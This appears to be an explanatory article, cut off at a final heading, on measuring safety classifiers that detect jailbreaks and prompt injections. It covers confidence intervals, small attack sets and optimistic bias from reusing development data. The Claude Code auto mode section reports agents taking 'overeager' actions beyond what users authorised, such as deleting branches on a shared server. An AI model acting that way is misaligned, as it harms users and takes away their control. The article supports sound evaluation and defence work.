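# Small evaluation sets and reused validation sets in safety-classifier reports: confidence intervals and optimistic bias

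## How a safety classifier is scored

A safety classifier is a model that labels requests, replies or actions as harmful or benign, so that a system can block the harmful ones or send them to a person for review. It usually runs separately from the AI model it protects. Some classifiers check what users type, some check the model's replies, and others check the emails, web pages and records that an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) reads as it works. In a jailbreak, a user disguises a harmful request, for example as role-play, to get the model to comply. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as a calendar entry, hoping the model will follow them. Evaluations count both as attacks, along with undisguised harmful requests.

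Teams choose among classifiers by their scores on public benchmarks. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) notes this practice for prompt-injection detectors. The scores are often based on a few dozen attacks, and often on examples that also guided the classifier's development. Testing on so few attacks makes a score uncertain, and a confidence interval is a range that expresses this uncertainty. Reusing development examples tends to make the score too favourable, which a confidence interval does not correct.

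### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers produce a score and flag a request if the score reaches a chosen threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that gives each request 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm, such as fraud or biological weapons. By default, it flags the request if any score reaches 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests.

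Changing the threshold to reduce one type of error can greatly increase the other. Liu tested a detector named PIGuard on tool outputs from AgentDojo, a simulated environment for testing agents. At the default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the outputs that contained an injection and flagged 20.0% of the benign ones. At a threshold high enough to limit false alarms to 1%, it caught 2.1% of the outputs that contained an injection. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) set a very low threshold for a large language model acting as a judge. On the examples they used to set it, the judge missed no attacks but flagged 98.6% of the benign inputs. An error rate therefore describes a classifier at one threshold, and a reported rate is incomplete without that threshold.

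How many false alarms are acceptable also depends on what happens after a flag. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such classifiers, false alarms block safe content and annoy users, while misses expose users to unsafe content. In Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a first classifier that uses little compute passes whatever it flags to a more accurate second one. A first-stage flag does not by itself cause a refusal, so more false alarms are acceptable at that stage.

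Some systems have a third outcome besides allow and block, so evaluators must reduce three outcomes to two before counting errors. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) shows how much this choice can change the results. For the same run, the share of attacks caught is 94.77% or 0.80%, and the share of benign records flagged is 11.70% or 1.51%, depending on how the third outcome is counted.

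### Four counts and the measures built on them

Take an invented evaluation with 40 attacks and 200 benign requests. Once the threshold is fixed, every example falls into one of four cells.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 36 caught | 4 missed | 40 |
| Benign requests | 10 flagged | 190 passed | 200 |

Each decision by a safety classifier is a true positive (harmful content caught), a false negative (harmful content missed), a false positive (harmless content flagged) or a true negative (harmless content passed). The usual measures are all fractions calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

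| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate (false-negative rate, FNR) | 4 / 40 | 10% |
| Recall (one minus the miss rate) | 36 / 40 | 90% |
| False-alarm rate (false-positive rate, FPR) | 10 / 200 | 5% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 36 / (36 + 10) | 78.3% |
| Accuracy (share of all examples labelled correctly) | (36 + 190) / 240 | 94.2% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 2 × 36 / (2 × 36 + 10 + 4) | 83.7% |

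Accuracy is the easiest of these metrics to misread. A classifier that never flags anything would miss every attack but still score 83.3% here, because it would get all 200 benign requests right.

Precision depends on the mix of examples as well as on the classifier. Suppose the same classifier, with the same two error rates, screens 100,000 real requests, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 90 of the attacks but also flags 5% of the 99,900 benign requests, or 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that because benign requests far outnumber attacks, a usable detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, and they compare detectors at a rate of 0.1%. At that rate, their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks and the earlier PromptGuard caught 9.4%.

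F1 also depends on the mix of harmful and safe requests, and it combines two kinds of error that an operator may weigh very differently. In Ovalle and colleagues' results on harmful requests, their classifier and a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, have almost the same F1, 88.8% and 88.5%. But when each may flag at most 5% of safe requests, their classifier catches 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek catches 46.6%, a difference the F1 scores don't show. At a 10% limit, the two are close again, at 88.6% and 87.3%. DeepSeek's scores cluster near 0 and 1, so few thresholds are available between lax and very strict, and the strict ones discard many correct flags.

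### Two denominators

The invented evaluation has 240 examples. The miss rate is the share of the 40 attacks (the attack denominator) that the classifier misses, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the 200 benign requests (the benign denominator) that it flags. One more missed attack therefore raises the miss rate by 2.5 percentage points, while one more false alarm raises the false-alarm rate by only 0.5 points. If the evaluators added 2,000 benign requests, they could report a test of 2,240 examples, but their estimate of the miss rate would be no more precise because it would still be based on 40 attacks.

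The published size of a test set can hide a shortage of either attacks or benign examples. Lan and colleagues tested on 47,611 examples, of which 36,128 came from BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in material such as emails and tables. That portion has 36,075 attacks and 53 benign examples. It can give a very precise estimate of the miss rate on BIPIA's attacks, but a single false alarm changes its false-alarm rate by almost two percentage points. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), a report on a small classifier for Russian and English, includes a test with the opposite shortage, in which only 61 of 945 replies are harmful. The synthetic benchmark in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) is small in both groups, with 30 attacks and 50 benign samples.

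Breaking a result down by category shrinks the denominator further. Ovalle and colleagues have 1,479 harmful requests, which is a lot for this field, but each of the 14 categories contains only 87 to 157 of them. The classifier catches 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, or 96 out of 157.

Attacks are scarce because people must find them and then agree on how to label them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming (paid or invited attempts to break a system), and *GLiGuard* (2026) traces a substantial share of one classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. Owners also keep some collections private, as Oblakov and colleagues do with their evaluation sets, so outsiders have fewer attacks to test on.

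### Sets with only attacks

Some evaluation sets have no benign examples. Removing the 200 benign requests from the invented evaluation leaves 36 caught attacks and 4 missed ones. The miss rate is still 10%, but the false-alarm rate is now undefined, because it is 0 divided by 0. Precision is 100% whatever the classifier flags, because every flagged request is an attack. F1 rises from 83.7% to 94.7% although the classifier has not changed.

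A program that flags everything would score better still on the 40 attacks alone, with perfect recall, precision, accuracy and F1. On all 240 examples, its false-alarm rate would be 100% and its F1 would be 28.6%. Some real detectors come close to flagging everything. Liu left two published ones out of the main comparison because they flagged every harmless excerpt from software documentation and more than three quarters of benign tool outputs. One also flagged two of five plain sentences, like remarks about nice weather.

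Oblakov and colleagues tested their classifier on a reserved set of 156 requests, all of them attacks. It missed 14, for a miss rate of 9.0% and an F1 of 0.953. They point out that a classifier that always answers "unsafe" would have scored perfectly. The set also included replies to those requests, 71 of them safe, and the classifier flagged 40 of the 71. The score on requests could not have revealed this, though false alarms on replies are a different matter from false alarms on requests.

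A classifier that flags everything can still earn a high F1 when the test set includes only a few benign examples. With 200 attacks and 40 benign requests, its F1 is 90.9%. On XSafety, a public benchmark, Oblakov and colleagues found that one classifier with an F1 of 96.0% had flagged every benign item. Reports should therefore give the false-alarm rate beside the miss rate, at the same threshold, but many do not. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveys 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned documents (texts planted where an AI system will retrieve them) and finds that 12 give no false-alarm rate at the setting the defence would actually use.

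A set with only benign examples can measure how often a classifier raises false alarms, but not how many attacks it misses. *Semalith v1.4* (Addagada, 2026) reports that its classifier flagged none of 208 benign requests to agents. A classifier that never flags anything would get the same result, so results on attacks are needed to tell the two apart.

### Training, development and holdout sets

An error rate also depends on what the developers had already done with the examples. Three kinds of set are worth distinguishing:

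- A training set supplies the examples to which developers fit the classifier's internal parameters.
- A development set is any set whose results influenced a decision about the classifier, such as which version to keep, what training data to add or where to put the threshold.
- A holdout set is one that developers score only after they have frozen the classifier. A clean disjoint holdout, in addition, shares no examples with the training or development data.

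*Dataset splitting*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Cambridge, gives "validation" and "tuning" as other names for the development phase. It recommends a separate development set whenever someone might change the system after a first test, and says test data should ideally be used only once.

Published reports sometimes call a set "held-out" even though its results influenced the classifier. Addagada uses the term for all 22 of Semalith's benchmarks and describes checking the training data for copies of them, so the label is fair with respect to training. The first version of Semalith caught 47% to 58% of the attacks in three parts of Mosscap, a benchmark of attempts to extract protected information. For a later version, Addagada added 13,827 training examples to address this weakness, and the figures rose to between 79% and 91%. Mosscap's results therefore influenced the classifier,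 which makes Mosscap a development set from that version on. Oblakov and colleagues also call four sets "held-out", but they state that three of them influenced decisions to accept or reject changes, and they report those three as development sets.

A set becomes a development set once it is used to choose a threshold. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), for example, uses 100 harmful and 100 harmless records and sets one threshold at the lowest score any harmful record received. The classifier then misses none of those 100 by construction, so its miss rate has to be measured on other attacks. Lan and colleagues kept the steps separate by comparing prompts on one group of examples, fitting their calibration settings on two others, and freezing everything before scoring the 47,611 examples.

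Even a hidden test set stops being a holdout once its results influence the choice of model. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, explain that the model and test set are then no longer independent, even if no developer ever sees an example. How much this inflates the score has to be calculated separately. Developers reuse sets because labelled examples are limited and because, as *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) recounts, the only known safe approach had been to collect a fresh holdout after each step that depended on earlier results. Allouah and Duchi also observe that benchmarks stay in use for years, so earlier scores influence the development of later models.

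### Sampling error and bias

A reported error rate can differ from the true one in two ways, and only one of them reliably shrinks as the set grows.

Sampling error is the difference between a measured rate and the true rate that arises by chance when a classifier is tested on a random sample. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of attacks of a certain kind. A random set of 40 will contain 4 misses on average, but 2 or 7 would not be unusual, and the reported miss rate would then be 5% or 17.5%. With 4,000 independently drawn attacks, the reported rate would usually fall between 9% and 11%.

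Bias is a consistent error in one direction, caused by how people chose, labelled or reused the examples. Suppose the 40 attacks all resemble the training data, and the classifier misses 10% of such attacks but 25% of the attacks that occur in use. If evaluators gather 4,000 more attacks like the first 40, their estimate will be very close to 10%, which is still about 15 percentage points too low.

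*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that its classifier scored 100.0% accuracy in every run when the prompts were split at random into training and test sets. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when three types of attack were withheld from training. The prompts came from shared templates, and in the random split 70.1% of the test rows had the same first 50 characters as a training row. Adding more test rows from those templates would have left the score near 100%.

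Bias can also make a classifier look worse than it is. The *GLiGuard* error analysis found benchmark items labelled safe that the classifier was arguably right to flag, and concluded that its true false-alarm rate is lower than the raw figure. A larger benchmark labelled the same way would contain the same proportion of these errors.

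## Confidence intervals from small numbers of attacks and benign requests

A confidence interval quantifies sampling error. A 95% interval is calculated with a method whose intervals would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. Any single interval may or may not contain the true rate, and the test alone is not enough to tell which. The most familiar of the several methods works badly on small sets and low error rates, which often occur together in reports on safety classifiers.

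### The normal interval

Suppose a classifier misses a share p of all attacks of some kind, and evaluators draw n of those attacks independently and at random. Score each attack 1 if the classifier misses it and 0 if it catches it. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add, so the number of misses has variance np(1 − p). Dividing the number of misses by n gives the observed rate and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

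standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Since nobody knows p, evaluators put the observed rate, r, in its place. With a large sample, r follows a bell-shaped normal distribution around p, and a normally distributed quantity falls within 1.96 standard errors of its mean 95% of the time. This gives the usual interval:

r ± 1.96 × √( r(1 − r) / n )

In the previous section's invented evaluation, the classifier missed 4 of 40 attacks. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 40), or 4.7 percentage points, and the interval runs from 0.7% to 19.3%.

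With fewer misses, the formula fails. For 1 miss in 40, it gives an interval of −2.3% to 7.3%, but a miss rate cannot be negative. For 0 misses, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point 0%, wrongly implying that 40 attacks can prove the classifier perfect. The interval also shrinks to a single point when the miss rate is 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gives the condition for a negative lower limit, which 1, 2 or 3 misses in 40 attacks would meet. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal interval for large samples.) The paper also reports both faults in real results from a LangChain test of tool use with only 20 questions.

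### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta-posterior intervals

The normal interval computes its standard error from the observed rate, which in a small sample may be far from the true rate. The Wilson interval instead computes a standard error for each possible true rate p, and includes p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For a true miss rate of 22%, the standard error with 40 attacks is 6.5 points. The observed 10% is 1.8 standard errors away, so the Wilson interval includes 22%, which the normal interval left out.

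The boundary cases solve a quadratic equation in p. Writing z for 1.96, the two limits are:

( r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

For 4 misses in 40 attacks, the 95% Wilson interval is 4.0% to 23.1%. Its centre is 13.5% rather than the observed 10%, as if the evaluators had added about two misses and two catches to their data. The limits always stay between 0 and 1, and the width is never zero.

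The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. If x is the number of misses, the lower limit is the true rate at which x or more misses would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which x or fewer misses would have that probability. Software finds both from the Beta distribution, a family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1:

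lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

The lower limit is 0 when x is 0, and the upper limit is 1 when x equals n. For 4 misses in 40, the interval is 2.8% to 23.7%.

The Beta-posterior interval is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the analyst believes before seeing the data. If every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely under the prior, the updated distribution after x misses in n attacks is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1). The interval's limits are its 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles, here 4.1% and 23.1%. Statisticians call this a credible interval. Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it, which is how many people wrongly interpret a confidence interval.

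The differences look small for 4 misses in 40 and matter more when errors are rare. Suppose the true miss rate is 5% and many evaluators each test on 40 random attacks. Summing the binomial probabilities gives the share of evaluators whose interval would contain 5%.

| Method | Interval for 4 misses in 40 | Share of intervals containing a true rate of 5%, n = 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7% to 19.3% | 86.8% |
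| Wilson | 4.0% to 23.1% | 95.2% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.8% to 23.7% | 98.6% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 4.1% to 23.1% | 95.2% |

The normal interval's coverage falls short mostly because of test sets with no misses. These make up 12.9% of the total, and each gives a zero-width interval at 0%.

For a single miss rate or false-alarm rate, the Wilson interval is a sensible default. Clopper-Pearson is better when coverage below 95% would be worse than an interval that is too wide, for example when a contract or regulator sets a maximum miss rate. The Beta posterior is useful for finding the probability that the rate exceeds some limit, or for including earlier evidence through the prior. The normal interval is fine when errors and correct decisions both number in the hundreds. A large n alone is not enough, because 10,000 requests with 2 false alarms contain very little information about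 false alarms.

### Testing the methods by simulation

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate they generated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 sets. On every set they computed each kind of interval at confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

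The normal interval contained the true rate less often than it should. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples a test set's own results thousands of times to see how much the score varies, also fell short. Like the normal interval, it has zero width when the test set has no errors, because resampling can only produce more sets with no errors. Only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level at every size. Clopper-Pearson was too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Their paper's subtitle warns against using the CLT below "a few hundred datapoints", but they decline to name an exact size at which the normal interval becomes safe.

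The design may favour the Bayesian method, because the simulated true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. Real miss rates are also mostly low, not spread evenly from 0 to 100%. To address this, the paper's appendix repeats the simulation with true rates clustered around 17%, 50% and 83%, and again with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. With the clustered rates, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on the smallest sets, but this problem faded quickly as the sets grew. The headline figure of 92.5% is an average over all true rates. At the low rates that developers aim for, the normal interval can do much worse, as the 86.8% in the table above shows.

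More recently, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested intervals in simulations using synthetic data and random subsets of real benchmark results. It likewise recommends Wilson intervals for a single pass/fail rate on 15 to 100 examples. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly all the conditions tested, and the paper strongly advises against using them with fewer than 100 examples. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

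### Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports both very precise and very imprecise error rates. Claude Code is an agent that runs commands and edits files for programmers. By default it asks the user for permission first, and users accept 93% of these prompts. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions instead. A fast first stage passes or flags each action, and a second stage reasons at more length about the flagged ones. The main targets are honest mistakes and "overeager" actions, where the agent tries to help but exceeds what the user authorised. In one case from the company's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches and it set about deleting branches on the shared server.

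Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The last set is small because, for each example, Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and a person has to capture and label it. The post gives rates without intervals, so the table adds Wilson intervals, calculated from the counts nearest to the rounded percentages.

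| Measure and set | Stage | Reported rate | Nearest count | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, real actions | First stage | 8.5% | 850 of 10,000 | 8.0% to 9.1% |
| False alarms, real actions | Full pipeline | 0.4% | 40 of 10,000 | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Misses, real overeager actions | First stage | 6.6% | none fits 52 | see below |
| Misses, real overeager actions | Full pipeline | 17% | 9 of 52 | 9.4% to 29.7% |
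| Misses, synthetic data leaks | First stage | 1.8% | 18 of 1,000 | 1.1% to 2.8% |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | Full pipeline | 5.7% | 57 of 1,000 | 4.4% to 7.3% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on overeager actions "the honest number". It should matter most to a user deciding whether to trust auto mode, but it is also by far the least precise. Given sampling error alone, the classifier could plausibly let through as few as one overeager action in eleven or as many as three in ten. Clopper-Pearson gives a similar range of 8.2% to 30.3%, and the Beta posterior gives 9.4% to 29.8%. The normal interval, 7.0% to 27.6%, is about two points too low at both ends, which makes the classifier look better. The Beta posterior also puts the probability of a true miss rate above 25% at about 11%.

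The intervals for the two kinds of attack do not overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 17% and 5.7%. The classifier seems to be worse at detecting overeager actions than data leaks, which fits Anthropic's account of the misses. In most of those Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The difference between the two kinds of attack is a reason not to pool the two sets. Together they would show 66 misses in 1,052, or 6.3%, with an interval of 5.0% to 7.9%. That interval excludes the 17% observed on real overeager actions, because 95% of the pooled examples are synthetic leaks.

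The first stage's 6.6% does not match a whole number of misses out of 52 actions, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The post does not explain the figure. Anthropic may have measured the first stage on a different version of the set, which would need at least 61 actions to give 6.6% (4 misses). Or it may have averaged several runs over the 52 actions, which would take at least seven runs (24 misses in 364 decisions). The figure could also be a mistake. The discrepancy matters little in practice, because the Wilson limits for 3 of 52, 4 of 52 and 4 of 61 all fall between 2% and 18%. But if Anthropic averaged repeated runs, the 17% may be an average too, and 9 of 52 would then be only the nearest whole count. The sample would still contain only 52 actions, however many times they were run.

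A formula for the interval assumes random, independent draws, which the 52 actions are not quite, because they include only actions that somebody noticed. If unnoticed actions are also harder for a classifier to catch, the true miss rate is higher than the measured rate. Several of the 52 may also come from the same session, which would make them less informative than 52 separate cases.

Anthropic also used this set during development. It tuned the first stage to catch more of the overeager test set than the second stage does, and accepted a false-alarm rate of 8.5% in exchange. It also compared versions of the classifier that read different parts of a session. Performance on the set dropped when the classifier could read the agent's own messages and tool results, which is partly why the final version reads only user messages and tool calls. The 52 examples are therefore a development set,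 and the range of 9.4% to 29.7% does not account for any optimistic bias from using them this way.

### Results on 6 and 32 examples

Per-category tables often contain even smaller denominators. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) tests a small model that reads a user's question together with the documents retrieved to answer it, and labels each pair safe, suspicious or malicious. Of the 659 test records, 342 are safe, 311 malicious and only 6 suspicious. The model found 99.4% of the malicious records, with a Wilson interval of 97.7% to 99.8%. It correctly labelled 1 of the 6 suspicious records, with a Wilson interval of 3.0% to 56.4%. The normal approximation would have given −13% to 46%.

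Rai rightly prints the interval and states that the estimate is too noisy to support a strong claim. The errors barely affect the overall accuracy of 97.4%, which would have risen by less than a point if the model had labelled all six records correctly. The practical harm may also be small, since the model called four of the five misjudged records malicious rather than safe.

A perfect score on a small number of examples is easy to misread. In a table of results on Semalith's validation data, Addagada's classifier scores 1.000 on precision and recall for evasion attacks, from 32 examples and with no interval. The Wilson interval for 32 correct out of 32 is 89.3% to 100%, so the classifier might still miss one such attack in ten. The table also shows 1.000 for 89 insurance questions, where the lower limit is 95.9%. Three of the table's 22 categories have fewer than 15 examples, the minimum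 that Arawjo's software requires for any calculation.

The perfect score may also not describe Semalith version 1.4, the subject of the report. The table's average F1 across categories is 87.6%, which Addagada reports for the first version; the figure given elsewhere for version 1.4 is 82.2%. The 32 examples also come from a validation split rather than a holdout, and a correct confidence interval would not change that.

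Addagada gives Wilson intervals for the 22 external benchmarks and marks those with fewer than 100 examples as indicative only. Anyone can check these intervals, because each depends on only two whole numbers. For 0 false alarms on 208 benign requests, one passage correctly gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Another gives 0.1% to 2.7%, which is the interval for the previous version's result of 1 false alarm in 208.

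### Intervals for F1

Miss rate, false-alarm rate, recall and accuracy are proportions, so the formulas above apply to them with the right denominator. F1 is not a proportion of any fixed group of examples, and it ignores the benign requests that the classifier correctly passes.

Addagada's table shows how an interval for F1 can be too narrow. Semalith has an F1 of 53.8% on the 4,793 messages in ToxicChat, with an interval of 52.4% to 55.2%. The Wilson formula gives the same interval for a classifier that got 53.8% of 4,793 messages right. Benign messages that the classifier correctly passed therefore narrowed the interval, even though they don't count toward F1.

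For F1, Bowyer and colleagues derive an approximate standard error, in which TP, FP and FN are the numbers of caught attacks, false alarms and missed attacks:

√( F1 × (1 − F1) × (2 − F1) / (2TP + FP + FN) )

The invented evaluation had 36 caught attacks, 10 false alarms and 4 misses, so its F1 of 83.7% has a standard error of 4.3 points and an approximate interval of 75% to 92%. Treating F1 as a proportion of all 240 examples would wrongly shrink the margin on either side from more than 8 points to about 5. The 75% to 92% interval also relies on a large sample, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian calculation for small sets. The analyst draws a few thousand sets of the four underlying rates from their posterior distribution, computes F1 for each set, and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the results. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true F1 about as often as they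 should, but bootstrap intervals did not.

### How many examples a given precision requires

The standard error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many examples. The next table gives Wilson intervals for observed rates of 10% and 50%. For a given n, the interval is widest at 50%.

| Examples (n) | Interval at 10% | Width in points | Interval at 50% | Width in points |
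|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.8% to 30.1% | 27.3 | 29.9% to 70.1% | 40.1 |
| 50 | 4.3% to 21.4% | 17.0 | 36.6% to 63.4% | 26.7 |
| 100 | 5.5% to 17.4% | 11.9 | 40.4% to 59.6% | 19.2 |
| 300 | 7.1% to 13.9% | 6.8 | 44.4% to 55.6% | 11.2 |
| 1,000 | 8.3% to 12.0% | 3.7 | 46.9% to 53.1% | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 9.4% to 10.6% | 1.2 | 49.0% to 51.0% | 2.0 |

For a miss rate, n is the number of attacks only, so a test set of 10,000 that contains 50 attacks belongs in the second row. At low rates, an interval that looks narrow in percentage points can be wide relative to the rate. With 10 misses in 100 attacks, the upper limit is more than three times the lower limit.

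Evaluators who are planning a test can turn the calculation around. If they expect a rate near p and want a margin of h on either side, they need roughly:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

| Expected rate | ±10 points | ±5 points | ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 865 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 1,537 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 2,401 |

These figures come from the normal approximation. Wilson intervals give slightly different figures, but the difference is too small to affect a plan. Someone who doesn't know what rate to expect can use the last row, which is the worst case.

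Anthropic's miss rate on overeager actions was near 17%. At that rate, a margin of 5 points would require about 217 examples, four times as many as Anthropic had, and a margin of 2 points would require nearly 1,400. Collecting that many may take a long time, because the examples come from employees catching Claude doing something dangerous. Synthetic attacks are much quicker to produce, but the miss rate on synthetic leaks was 5.7%, which suggests that a precise estimate on them is a poor substitute for an imprecise one on real overeager actions. Benign examples are easier to collect, and Anthropic could take its 10,000 from ordinary use.

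Public test sets for attacks on language models are also small. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) finds that common ones contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and that researchers often use only part of them, in one case just 40. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. With 40 prompts and the same success rate, the Wilson interval would be 35% to 65%. Two equally good defences could differ by 15 points in such a test by chance. Beyer and colleagues also re-examine a 2024 alignment paper by Guan and colleagues and conclude that some of its key results would have been inconclusive on the public datasets alone.

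### How often evaluators report uncertainty

Most evaluators leave out confidence intervals. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmark papers from leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The review covered benchmarks of every kind, and 8.1% of them were on alignment.

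Work on safety does not look much better. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* In 79% of them, the main or only measure was a proportion of passes and failures. A Wilson interval for such a proportion takes one line of code, yet the benchmarks typically report the proportion alone. The review also found some acknowledgment of uncertainty in 94% of the benchmarks, usually in a disclaimer. Readers cannot tell from such a disclaimer whether the score might be off by 1 point or 15.

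A smaller review, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), looked at studies that test AI hiring tools for bias. Of 28 reports of results, 21 gave point estimates with no measure of variability. Four always gave some measure of variability, but only one of them used confidence intervals.

None of these reviews counts safety-classifier reports separately, so the share that include confidence intervals is unknown. The auto mode post gives none, and Rai and Addagada give them for only some results. According to Arawjo, proposed guidelines from the Canadian AI Safety Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, call for evaluators to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals, but such guidance often doesn't recommend a method.

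Good reporting can take little space. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, repeats its main results table in an appendix with a 95% Wilson margin for every safety score. It lists the number of conversations behind each column, from 500 to 1,400, and notes that one score has a wider margin because it is based on 300 conversations instead of 537. A single ± figure is slightly inexact because Wilson intervals are lopsided near 0% and 100%, but readers can calculate both limits from the scores and the listed conversation counts.

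## Zero errors and very low error rates

A classifier that makes no errors in a test may still make them in use. A perfect score gives an upper bound on the error rate, and the bound depends only on the number of independent examples and the chosen confidence level.

### The upper bound after zero errors

Suppose a classifier misses a share p of attacks, and evaluators test it on n independent ones. It catches each attack with probability 1 − p, so it catches all n with probability (1 − p)^n. With 40 attacks and a true miss rate of 5%, that probability is 12.9%, so a perfect score is weak evidence against a 5% miss rate. With a true miss rate of 10%, it is 1.5%. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which a perfect score would have a probability of exactly 5%:

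(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 40 attacks, the bound is 7.2%. Taking logarithms turns the equation into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The 3 applies only at 95% confidence, so *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a commentary on small medical trials, recommends a more flexible formula. At 90% confidence the bound is about 2.3/n, and at 99% it is about 4.6/n.

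This bound is one-sided, because the whole 5% chance of being wrong lies above it. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side, so its Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The Wilson upper limit after zero errors is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

| Examples, all correct | 3/n | One-sided 95% bound | Clopper-Pearson upper limit, two-sided | Wilson upper limit, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
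| 40 | 7.50% | 7.22% | 8.81% | 8.76% |
| 176 | 1.70% | 1.69% | 2.07% | 2.14% |
| 320 | 0.94% | 0.93% | 1.15% | 1.19% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.37% | 0.38% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% | 0.037% | 0.038% |

The one-sided bound suits a yes-or-no question, such as whether the miss rate is below a contractual maximum. If the other rows in a table have two-sided intervals, the row with zero errors should have one too, because a one-sided bound would make it look about a quarter more precise than it is.

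### Zero misses on 320 prompts

*MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report an error rate of zero. The paper describes a guard that stores descriptions of past attacks next to similar harmless requests and checks them before deciding whether to block. The guard was tested on 320 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark, under six types of attack. It missed nothing under one type, for which the paper gives a Wilson upper limit of 1.2% and warns that a printed 0.0 "should not be read as a guarantee".

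Against another type of attack, MEMBRANE missed 0.3% of prompts, or about 1 in 320, with a confidence interval of 0.1% to 1.7%. This result is too close to the one for the attack where it missed nothing to show that it handles either type better. On that attack, however, the best competing guard missed 7.8%, with an interval of 5.3% to 11.3%, so sampling error probably doesn't explain the gap between the guards.

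The MEMBRANE figures are averages over three runs with different random seeds, but Choi and colleagues calculate each interval from a single run. All three runs judge the same 320 prompts. Counting these prompts three times, as 960, would have lowered the upper limit to 0.4% without adding any new attacks.

On AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks for agents, a rival guard named TrustAgent also missed none of the harmful tasks under one type of attack. The upper confidence limit on its miss rate is 2.1%, but it refused 80.7% of the harmless tasks.

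### How many error-free examples a claim needs

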